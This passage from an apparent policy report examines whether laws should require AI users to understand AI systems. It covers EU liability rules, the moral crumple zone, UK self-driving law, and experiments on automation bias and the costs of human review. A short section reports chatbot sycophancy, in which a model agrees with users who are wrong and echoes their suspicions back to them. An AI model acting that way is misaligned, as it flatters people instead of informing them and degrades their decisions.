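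The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. Fault-based claims therefore depend on each country's law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. The argument resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctance among national governments and said that the AI Act and the product liability rules already covered some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had objected in an interview that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone.

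The Socialists and Greens want to revive the withdrawn directive. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who led work on the July amendments to the AI Act, said the EU already had a full rulebook (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But her political group is divided. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was Parliament's rapporteur on the directive, called in the same debate for an international inspection regime with the three tools a law based on results would need: compulsory testing before release, incident notification, and liability.

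### The moral crumple zone

Critics who fear that a duty to understand AI would make scapegoating easier draw on *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

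In one of Elish's cases, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber employed a safety driver to monitor the system from the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

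Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since police believed she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. But Uber had chosen which safety features to switch off, and it had designed a job that required her to watch a machine for hours while doing nothing, which people are known to do badly.

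Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but the critics worry that a duty to understand would write the same pattern into law. Her account of aviation shows how this could happen. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, by that standard only the pilot can have failed. Likewise, once an officer has clear instructions and a certificate, a wrongful refusal will look like the officer's mistake.

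This is a good reason not to fine individual officers and not to let an agency use their certificates as a defence. It is a weaker reason for leaving them ignorant. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer and not the technicians, partly because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. A technician who could have recognised the fault would have been easier to blame, but she might also have stopped a second dose.

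### Moving responsibility for the driving

Britain has dealt with the risk of users being blamed for a self-driving car's mistakes by changing who is responsible for the driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove.

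The Act sets its standard in terms of results. The government must set safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to find the fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

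Under the Act, nobody in the car needs to know how its software works, but the user-in-charge must be fit and qualified to drive. If the car signals that she has to take over, her immunity ends once the time it gives her has run out, so she has to recognise the signal and know how to respond. In cars that the government has authorised to run with no user-in-charge, nobody on board has to do this, and a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties. The immunity does not cover ordinary driver assistance or a prototype that still needs a safety driver, so it would not have protected the driver in Tempe. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

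For self-driving cars, Parliament chose to make one company answerable and to allow only sufficiently safe vehicles on the road, rather than require every passenger to pass an exam on the car's sensors. That is surely the better choice for cars, but decisions about people are harder to regulate this way. A crash is visible, police investigate it, and most people agree on what careful driving is. But a wrongful benefit refusal may look exactly like a correct one, and officials disagree about how much fraud is worth tolerating to spare an honest claimant. Britain now permits most automated decisions about people as long as organisations provide safeguards, but it does not require them to show first that their software decides as well as a careful official.

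### Harm that comes before the remedy

Opponents of regulating results reply that a court can act only after someone has been harmed. Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud before it stopped deciding cases on its own in 2015. The state did not agree to a $20 million settlement with the people affected until 2022, and by then some of them had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

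The prospect of paying compensation gives organisations little reason to be careful when few victims claim it, so deterrence does little to make up for the delay in payment. If only one in five wrongly refused claimants sues, courts would have to award each claimant who sues five times her loss to make the agency pay for all the harm, which European courts are unlikely to do. An auditor can estimate the total number of wrongful refusals without waiting for victims to come forward. The legislature could charge the agency for that total, and the money could fund compensation for people who never knew they had a claim.

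Proof is another obstacle. A claimant may not know that software was involved, let alone how it failed. For injuries, the product liability directive makes proof much easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand, and if the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is still too complex, the injured person only has to show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the harm, without explaining how the AI works internally. In many countries, providers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive does not help people with purely financial losses.

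A law that regulates only results may leave nobody able to stop an error when the decision is made. Supporters of such a law answer that an organisation that has to pay for its errors will employ someone to catch them if that person prevents more harm than she costs, and that it should not have to employ anyone if software alone does better. A trial or an audit can also reveal many errors, but some are too rare to appear in a sample of 400 files. An auditor may never see the case of a claimant who opened a new bank account because she had left a violent partner, and a court may compensate her only a year later. An officer who reads her file before the payment stops can telephone her if the officer notices that something is wrong.

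## Whether better understanding helps people catch AI errors

People who favour a legal minimum of understanding, duties on organisations, or regulation of results disagree on four practical questions: whether understanding an AI system helps people catch its errors, what requiring that understanding would cost, whether anyone could enforce the requirement, and whether it could work for AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input on each. The first question matters most to the case for a legal minimum. If officers who pass an exam miss as many wrong scores as those who fail it, the exam loses its main purpose, although claimants might still want an officer who can explain the decision.

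### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his co-authors tested whether doctors who have studied AI still follow its bad advice. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six.

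About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% for physicians given unaltered advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. Both groups saw the same advice in three cases, so the errors probably lowered scores by more than 14 points in the cases that contained them. If the groups did equally well on the shared cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

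Automation bias may not explain all of that gap, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Suppose a physician would score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. If the advice is bad in half her cases, she would score 80% even if she ignored every error, because she would have no useful help in those cases.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did include an unassisted comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, with an AI assistant's suggestions shown on screen in some and hidden in others. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. Even the doctors who didn't see it often gave the same wrong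 answer, because the cases were hard and people make some of the same mistakes as software. Seeing the suggestion could therefore explain only the 17-point difference, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

The Lahore trial has a second limit that matters more for the law. The researchers randomised the errors but not the training, which all 44 physicians had received. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial therefore neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. Akhtar (2025) registered a related trial from the same university, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, which has the same limit because every doctor had taken a course and the researchers randomised only access to ChatGPT.

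Participants in the trial still showed a good deal of automation bias after a twenty-hour course, which is far more training than most employers will offer under the EU's weakened literacy duty. Lawmakers would be wrong to treat a certificate of attendance as proof that someone can safely rely on AI.

### Trials of training itself

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to AI training, and those who have mostly studied students and online volunteers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. The shorter one only introduced ChatGPT. The students then solved eight maths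 puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

Students who had read the longer text adopted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the other group, and that difference was statistically significant. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious of the recommendations without making them much better at telling good ones from bad.

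In the exam described earlier, the benefits officer decides 60 files, 40 with right scores and 20 with wrong ones. An officer who relied on the scores the way the second group relied on ChatGPT would decide about 41 files correctly. One who relied on them the way readers of the longer text did would catch one or two more wrong scores but reject about seven more right ones, and so would decide only 35 or 36 correctly.

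The study was small, and students read the text for only about four minutes. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect on over-reliance could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. Students who read the text did not report knowing significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group, so the text may have failed to teach the part that matters most.

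Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who found in 2021 that people relied less on bad advice after a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data. That warning is closer to what people would learn under a minimum-understanding rule, because it was about where the model was likely to fail.

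Teaching that includes practice has also done better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it and judged the result. Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, used a chatbot to work on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

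Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better marks, which suggests that they learned something more useful than general suspicion. However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than two days.

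A course can also change a chatbot's answers without improving people's decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with a chatbot and then revised it. Everybody watched an introduction to AI literacy. Half then learned general tips on prompting, and the other half learned to counter sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In the second group, the chatbot was much less likely to put items in the same wrong positions as the user had, but the final rankings were no more accurate. The experiment had no group without training, so it cannot show whether either course is better than none.

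Koyuturk and colleagues also found that people whose first rankings were worse received worse advice, because the chatbot built on their mistakes. An officer who tells a chatbot that a claimant seems dishonest could likewise get her own suspicion back, better written. Her knowledge of benefits fraud would then affect both the quality of the advice and her ability to judge it.

A regulator could not tell whether a course had worked by asking the people who took it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment with 274 people, those who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict how they behaved with a chatbot. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI,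 Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. These findings favour a practical exam over a questionnaire, and perhaps over a written test too.

### Experience in the subject

The evidence that knowing the subject helps people catch AI errors is more consistent than the evidence that knowing about AI does. Sánchez recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

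| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that bought accurate software and tracked only its average results would therefore have little idea which of its radiologists could catch an error.

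The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary screening, where AI errs much less often and a mistake has consequences for a patient. It also cannot show that experience caused the difference, because experience was not randomly assigned and people who stay in radiology for decades may differ from those who leave. But other studies also found that more experienced people were less affected. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, found that more senior trainees were much less susceptible.

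*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* is more informative because it measured both kinds of mistake. Doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI system. On an index where values above 1 mean that the AI is leading people towards wrong diagnoses, students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. A second index measured how far people held on to their own wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. Students scored 1.1 and the experienced doctors 0.68. The experienced doctors were therefore less easily misled by wrong advice and also more willing to accept correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires both, which the Estonian text did not achieve.

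Subject knowledge may matter so much because people also follow bad advice from humans. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A better grasp of the disease would probably help physicians reject such advice, while a course on machine learning would not help much.

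Experience only partly protects against AI errors. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. Less experienced people also have the most to gain when AI is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, notes that benefit and risk are concentrated in the same junior readers. A rule that kept novices from using AI would therefore protect patients from some errors caused by relying on it, but expose them to others that it would have helped novices avoid.

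People may also lose expertise as they use an AI tool. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. When working without AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as an early warning, because the comparison was not randomised and the mix of patients may have changed. If the effect is real, lawmakers who relied on professional qualifications would have to consider whether people still had the skills they qualified with.

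### What the annotation experiment adds

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on this question, showed 2,784 people tables from companies' environmental reports and, without giving them a course first, asked them to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants corrected 82% of figures with typos, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They corrected only 31% of figures when spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

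The difficulty here came from the subject, not the AI. Anyone could compare two numbers, but few participants could tell whether a correctly copied number was the right one to report, even though they had all completed a tutorial on the rules and could see the rules at the bottom of each screen. Giving people information was evidently not enough to enable them to use it. The contrast is based on very few tables, though, and some of those may just have been unusually confusing.

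The experiment also tested whether extra work discourages people from correcting an AI. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. Those with the extra task rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. If a benefits agency makes an officer write a justification only when she departs from a score, she will probably depart from it less often, including when it is wrong. Requiring a justification whether she follows the score or not would remove that bias, but she would have to type more. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference.

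### Errors that a single case does not reveal

Practice and subject knowledge do little to help people catch an error that is visible only across many cases. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants. They showed little bias without advice, but when a simulated AI system made severely biased recommendations, they followed them around 90% of the time. A recruiter who sees the system recommend one qualified applicant over another cannot tell from that comparison alone that it nearly always recommends people of one group.

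Doctors have the same difficulty. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge the false alarm rate for themselves.

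Knowledge of a particular system is most clearly useful here, because clinical skill can't replace it. A nurse who knows that only 12 in 100 alerts are right will treat an alert as a reason to look at the patient, while one who assumes that most are right may order treatment. But someone has to count the errors before the nurse can learn about them, and a hospital that has counted them may prefer to repair or drop the model. The sepsis case therefore supports a duty on the hospital at least as strongly as a duty on the nurse.

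### Explanations before and after 2025

For years, many researchers hoped that AI systems could give people the understanding they lacked by explaining each output. The experiments that Green reviewed in 2021 did not support this hope. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* summarises a later randomised study in which exposure to a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Explanations did not fully offset the drop.

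Those studies mostly concerned older kinds of explanation, such as coloured patches on an X-ray. Later work has mostly confirmed their results for language models, even though these models can give their reasons in fluent prose and cite their sources. It has also shown more precisely what happens.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and lay people made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only an answer and that answer was wrong, the tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and the lay people 75.5%. When it added only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The persuasive writing may have cancelled out the tutors' advantage. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that different formats mislead different people. People without AI experience switched to a wrong answer 73.3% of the time when given written explanations.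 People with AI experience were most vulnerable to bar charts, which misled them 59% of the time. They were also slightly less willing to accept a correction when the AI was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) measured how often people followed correct AI advice and how often they overrode incorrect advice. The AI was right in three-quarters of the trials. Participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice with one form of presentation, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with a richer one. The richer presentation made them more likely to follow the AI but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The share of appropriate decisions about whether to follow the AI still rose from about 62% to 67%, but only because the AI was usually right. If it had been right less than 47% of the time, the richer presentation would have lowered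 that share.

Showing the steps an AI took raises trust as well. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared two versions of the same model on 315 cases. One version could search medical guidelines and use other tools, and it displayed what it had done. The physicians preferred that version's reasoning in 84% of cases, but they also ranked some of its incorrect answers as the ones they would be most willing to adopt.

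### How often the AI must be right for citations to help

Citations look like a better kind of explanation. Fok and Weld argued that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer. A doctor can check whether a cited passage supports the recommendation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) examines what doctors do with citations.

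Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. After answering each question alone, they saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

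In 219 decisions, the physician and CORA had given different answers and one of them was right. The results depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician adopts its answer | CORA wrong: physician keeps her own |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
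| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A supportive citation made physicians more likely to accept good advice but much less likely to reject bad advice. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is right when it and the physician disagree. If that share is *p*, physicians end up right in 0.77*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) of disagreements with a supportive citation and 0.34*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*) without one. The citation therefore helps when 0.43*p* is greater than 0.57(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 57%.

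CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements (78%). At that rate, a physician would end up right about 68% of the time with a supportive citation and 47% without one, so the citations would be well worth including.

But supportive citations may make an expert less accurate when she disagrees with an AI, even if the AI is very accurate. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right in 90% of cases and make their mistakes independently. Only the AI is right in 9% of cases, and only the doctor is right in another 9%, so the AI is right in half of their disagreements. On the figures above, supportive citations would lower the doctor's accuracy in those disagreements from 63% to 56%. If a colleague is right in only 70% of cases, the same AI would be right in 79% of their disagreements, and the citations would help her.

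A user therefore needs to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with her, which she cannot work out from the system's overall accuracy. The AI Act will require the instructions for use to state the expected accuracy, but no provider can state how often the AI is right in disagreements with each user. An agency could estimate this by giving each officer old files with known outcomes, much as the practical exam does.

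The 57% threshold is only a rough guide, because the study does not show that the citations caused the difference. Every answer came with citations, and the researchers did not vary their quality. The lower row of the table covers cases where the physician saw citations but found none supportive. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have judged them more generously. Removing the citations would not necessarily raise resistance to wrong answers to 92%.

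The 35% is also based on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Varying that figure across its interval while holding the others fixed moves the threshold from 64% to 48%. The calculation also assumes that accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is often untrue in medicine. Chanda and colleagues call their estimates of harmful reliance imprecise and observational, and propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

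Even so, the result casts doubt on the hope that a course in critical evaluation will solve the problem. These physicians formed their own view first, opened the sources and asked whether the sources supported the answer, as such a course would recommend. According to Chanda and colleagues, a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

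### General warnings and warnings about one answer

An employer could instead warn people to be careful. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and let its quality decline. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

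The annotation experiment does not clearly contradict this, even though participants who already disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards their results were wrong, so suspicion was bound to help. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good. The researchers also measured people's attitudes without changing them, so the attitudes may not have caused the difference, and fewer than half of the participants answered the questions on attitudes.

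Warnings work better when they are about a specific answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the Lahore trial with 72 physicians, all of whom again had AI training. They gave every physician recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT on six cases, with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other gave an accuracy rating for that recommendation, based on the average from three other language models, with a red, amber or green light.

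The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), on top of whatever their training had achieved. We can't tell how much of the 14-point loss in the first trial the cues recovered, because the second trial had no group with error-free advice. The second trial also tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects. A course could teach the first cue, which is a fact about the system in general, but it couldn't teach in advance which recommendations will be wrong. If the coloured light produced most of the gain, the trial is better evidence for second opinions than for understanding.

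A green light can also be wrong, because language models sometimes make the same mistakes and three of them may approve a wrong recommendation. A physician who sees green might then be no more likely to keep her own correct diagnosis than one who sees a citation supporting the recommendation. To find out, researchers would have to report how physicians performed when the light was wrong, as well as their average score.

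Such a light has the advantage of reaching people who would never check for themselves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people fact-checking tools to use while they searched for information with a chatbot. Some always used the tools and others never did, and many kept relying on wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but this may be because careful people consult more sources.

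### Testing a course on one system

Advocates of a minimum-understanding rule propose giving working officials a course on the particular system they use. None of these experiments gave officials such a course and then counted the wrong outputs they caught. Most tested a few minutes or hours of general teaching, often on people who knew little about the subject and had nothing at stake.

A large benefits agency could run the missing trial by randomly assigning some of its officers to a course on the error rates and blind spots of its fraud-scoring system. Every officer, trained or not, would then review 60 old files, 20 of which have wrong scores. If untrained officers catch half of the wrong scores and officers differ moderately in skill, about 56 officers in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. The agency would also have to count how many correct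 scores each group rejected. It should repeat the test some months later, when officers have forgotten part of what they learned.

A third group of officers could skip the course and see a warning light beside each score. If they did as well as the trained officers, legislators who care mainly about errors would have little reason to make the course compulsory. If the trained officers did clearly better, that would be direct evidence for a legal minimum, and the remaining dispute would be over whether the improvement justified the burden of training.

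## What a minimum would cost in lost benefits of automation

A course that helps officers catch errors could still leave the public worse off. The teaching and the exam cost money. Officers who check each output more carefully will decide fewer cases a day, and they will probably reject some correct outputs too. Some organisations may also decide that a useful system is no longer worth the trouble. Nobody has measured these effects for a general minimum-understanding rule, because the EU, Britain and the United States don't have one. Research on related questions gives some idea of their size.

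### Training and testing

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has estimated what it would cost organisations to read its new guidance on solely automated decisions. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), assumes that one manager reads the guidance, about 14,000 words, once in 3 hours and 10 minutes. At £35 an hour, including non-wage costs, that comes to £111 per organisation. The ICO calls this a lower bound because several teams in a large organisation would have to read the guidance.

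At the same hourly rate, a 20-hour course like the one the physicians in the Lahore trial had taken would cost £700 per person in working time, excluding teaching and examination. If the certificate lasted a year, the course would add 35p per file for a caseworker who decided 2,000 files with AI in that time, and £35 per check for the owner of a small letting agency who used software to screen 20 tenants.

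That difference explains why EU legislators worried about smaller firms when they weakened the AI literacy duty. The European Parliament and Council also noted that firms that have just outgrown the legal definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise face similar administrative burdens, and extended some of the AI Act's concessions to them. But a wrongful rejection harms a tenant just as much when the agency is small, so exempting small firms would save them money but leave some tenants worse off. A trade body could instead write one short test for everybody who uses the same product.

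### Slower decisions

Many organisations already pay people to check AI output. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67% reported significant checking. A minimum would therefore add to the cost of reviews that most of these organisations already do.

It is unclear how much time a required minimum of understanding would add, because using AI sometimes saves time and sometimes takes more. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with a chatbot made better decisions about patients' care but spent longer on each case. In an earlier trial on diagnosis, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians took a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

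One design for a minimum would make the officer record her own view before she sees the score. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested something similar with 70 American physicians and a system built on GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own, and the others answered first. Those who answered first took 688 seconds on average, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. At £35 an hour, 92 seconds costs about 90p. Over 2,000 files, the extra time adds up to 51 hours, or more than a week's work.

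The extra time did not clearly improve the physicians' decisions. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first may also have influenced the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the analysis repeated all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when she had not. If a law requires officers to form a view first, it should also require the software to produce its score without access to that view.

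### Systems that organisations never adopt

The ICO estimates that only 1% (about 44,000) of British businesses that handled digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, although 10% of large firms did. It also cites surveys in which 34% of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a leading barrier to adopting new tools, and 37% of business leaders had no plans to adopt AI, largely because the rules were unclear.

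These surveys do not show that a minimum would discourage adoption, because they asked about regulation in general and some of the complaints were about vagueness. A test with a fixed pass mark is burdensome but clear. It might deter a firm that uses AI informally today, but reassure one that fears failing a vague standard such as "necessary competence". It might also make the public more willing to accept AI, since 91% of British adults worry that computers will make important decisions without human input. A rule limited to high-stakes decisions would also leave a lot of automation unaffected. In financial services, firms class 62% of automated decision-making uses as low importance.

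The possible loss is large for the systems that detect fraud in British benefits. The DWP estimates that the algorithms it uses against Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. If a badly designed minimum cost the department even 5% of that, the loss would be £80 million. The ICO repeats the department's estimate and mentions the interrupted income and distress of honest claimants wrongly flagged by a model, but it doesn't put a monetary value on their losses.

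The ICO put a monetary value on few of the guidance's effects. Apart from the cost of reading the guidance, its main figure is a saving of £4.7 million a year on legal advice, which a footnote attributes to the 2025 Act rather than the guidance. It could say only that automated decisions probably affect millions of people, and it did not estimate the cost of changing procedures or the value of the harm that better procedures would prevent. Its conclusion that the guidance will do more good than harm therefore rests on judgement. Officials assessing a minimum-understanding rule would lack the same figures, and would also have to guess how much the rule improved decisions.

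Some systems are useful because they don't need an expert. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist reading the images. It identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. A rule requiring operators to be able to judge each image themselves would keep this software out of clinics without an eye specialist, which need it most. If operators instead had to know when a photograph is too poor to use and where to send a patient with a positive result, the rule would sacrifice very little of this benefit.

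### What human review adds and subtracts

The largest loss may come from people overriding correct outputs, though this never appears in a training budget. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

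The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, and people managed 55%. When people saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, they scored 69%, so they must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. In a version of the experiment that used photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

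In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision, as a benefits officer does. If the pattern holds, requiring a person's judgement helps most where people are still better than the software and does most harm where the software is better. The experiments are old by AI standards, and software now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023.

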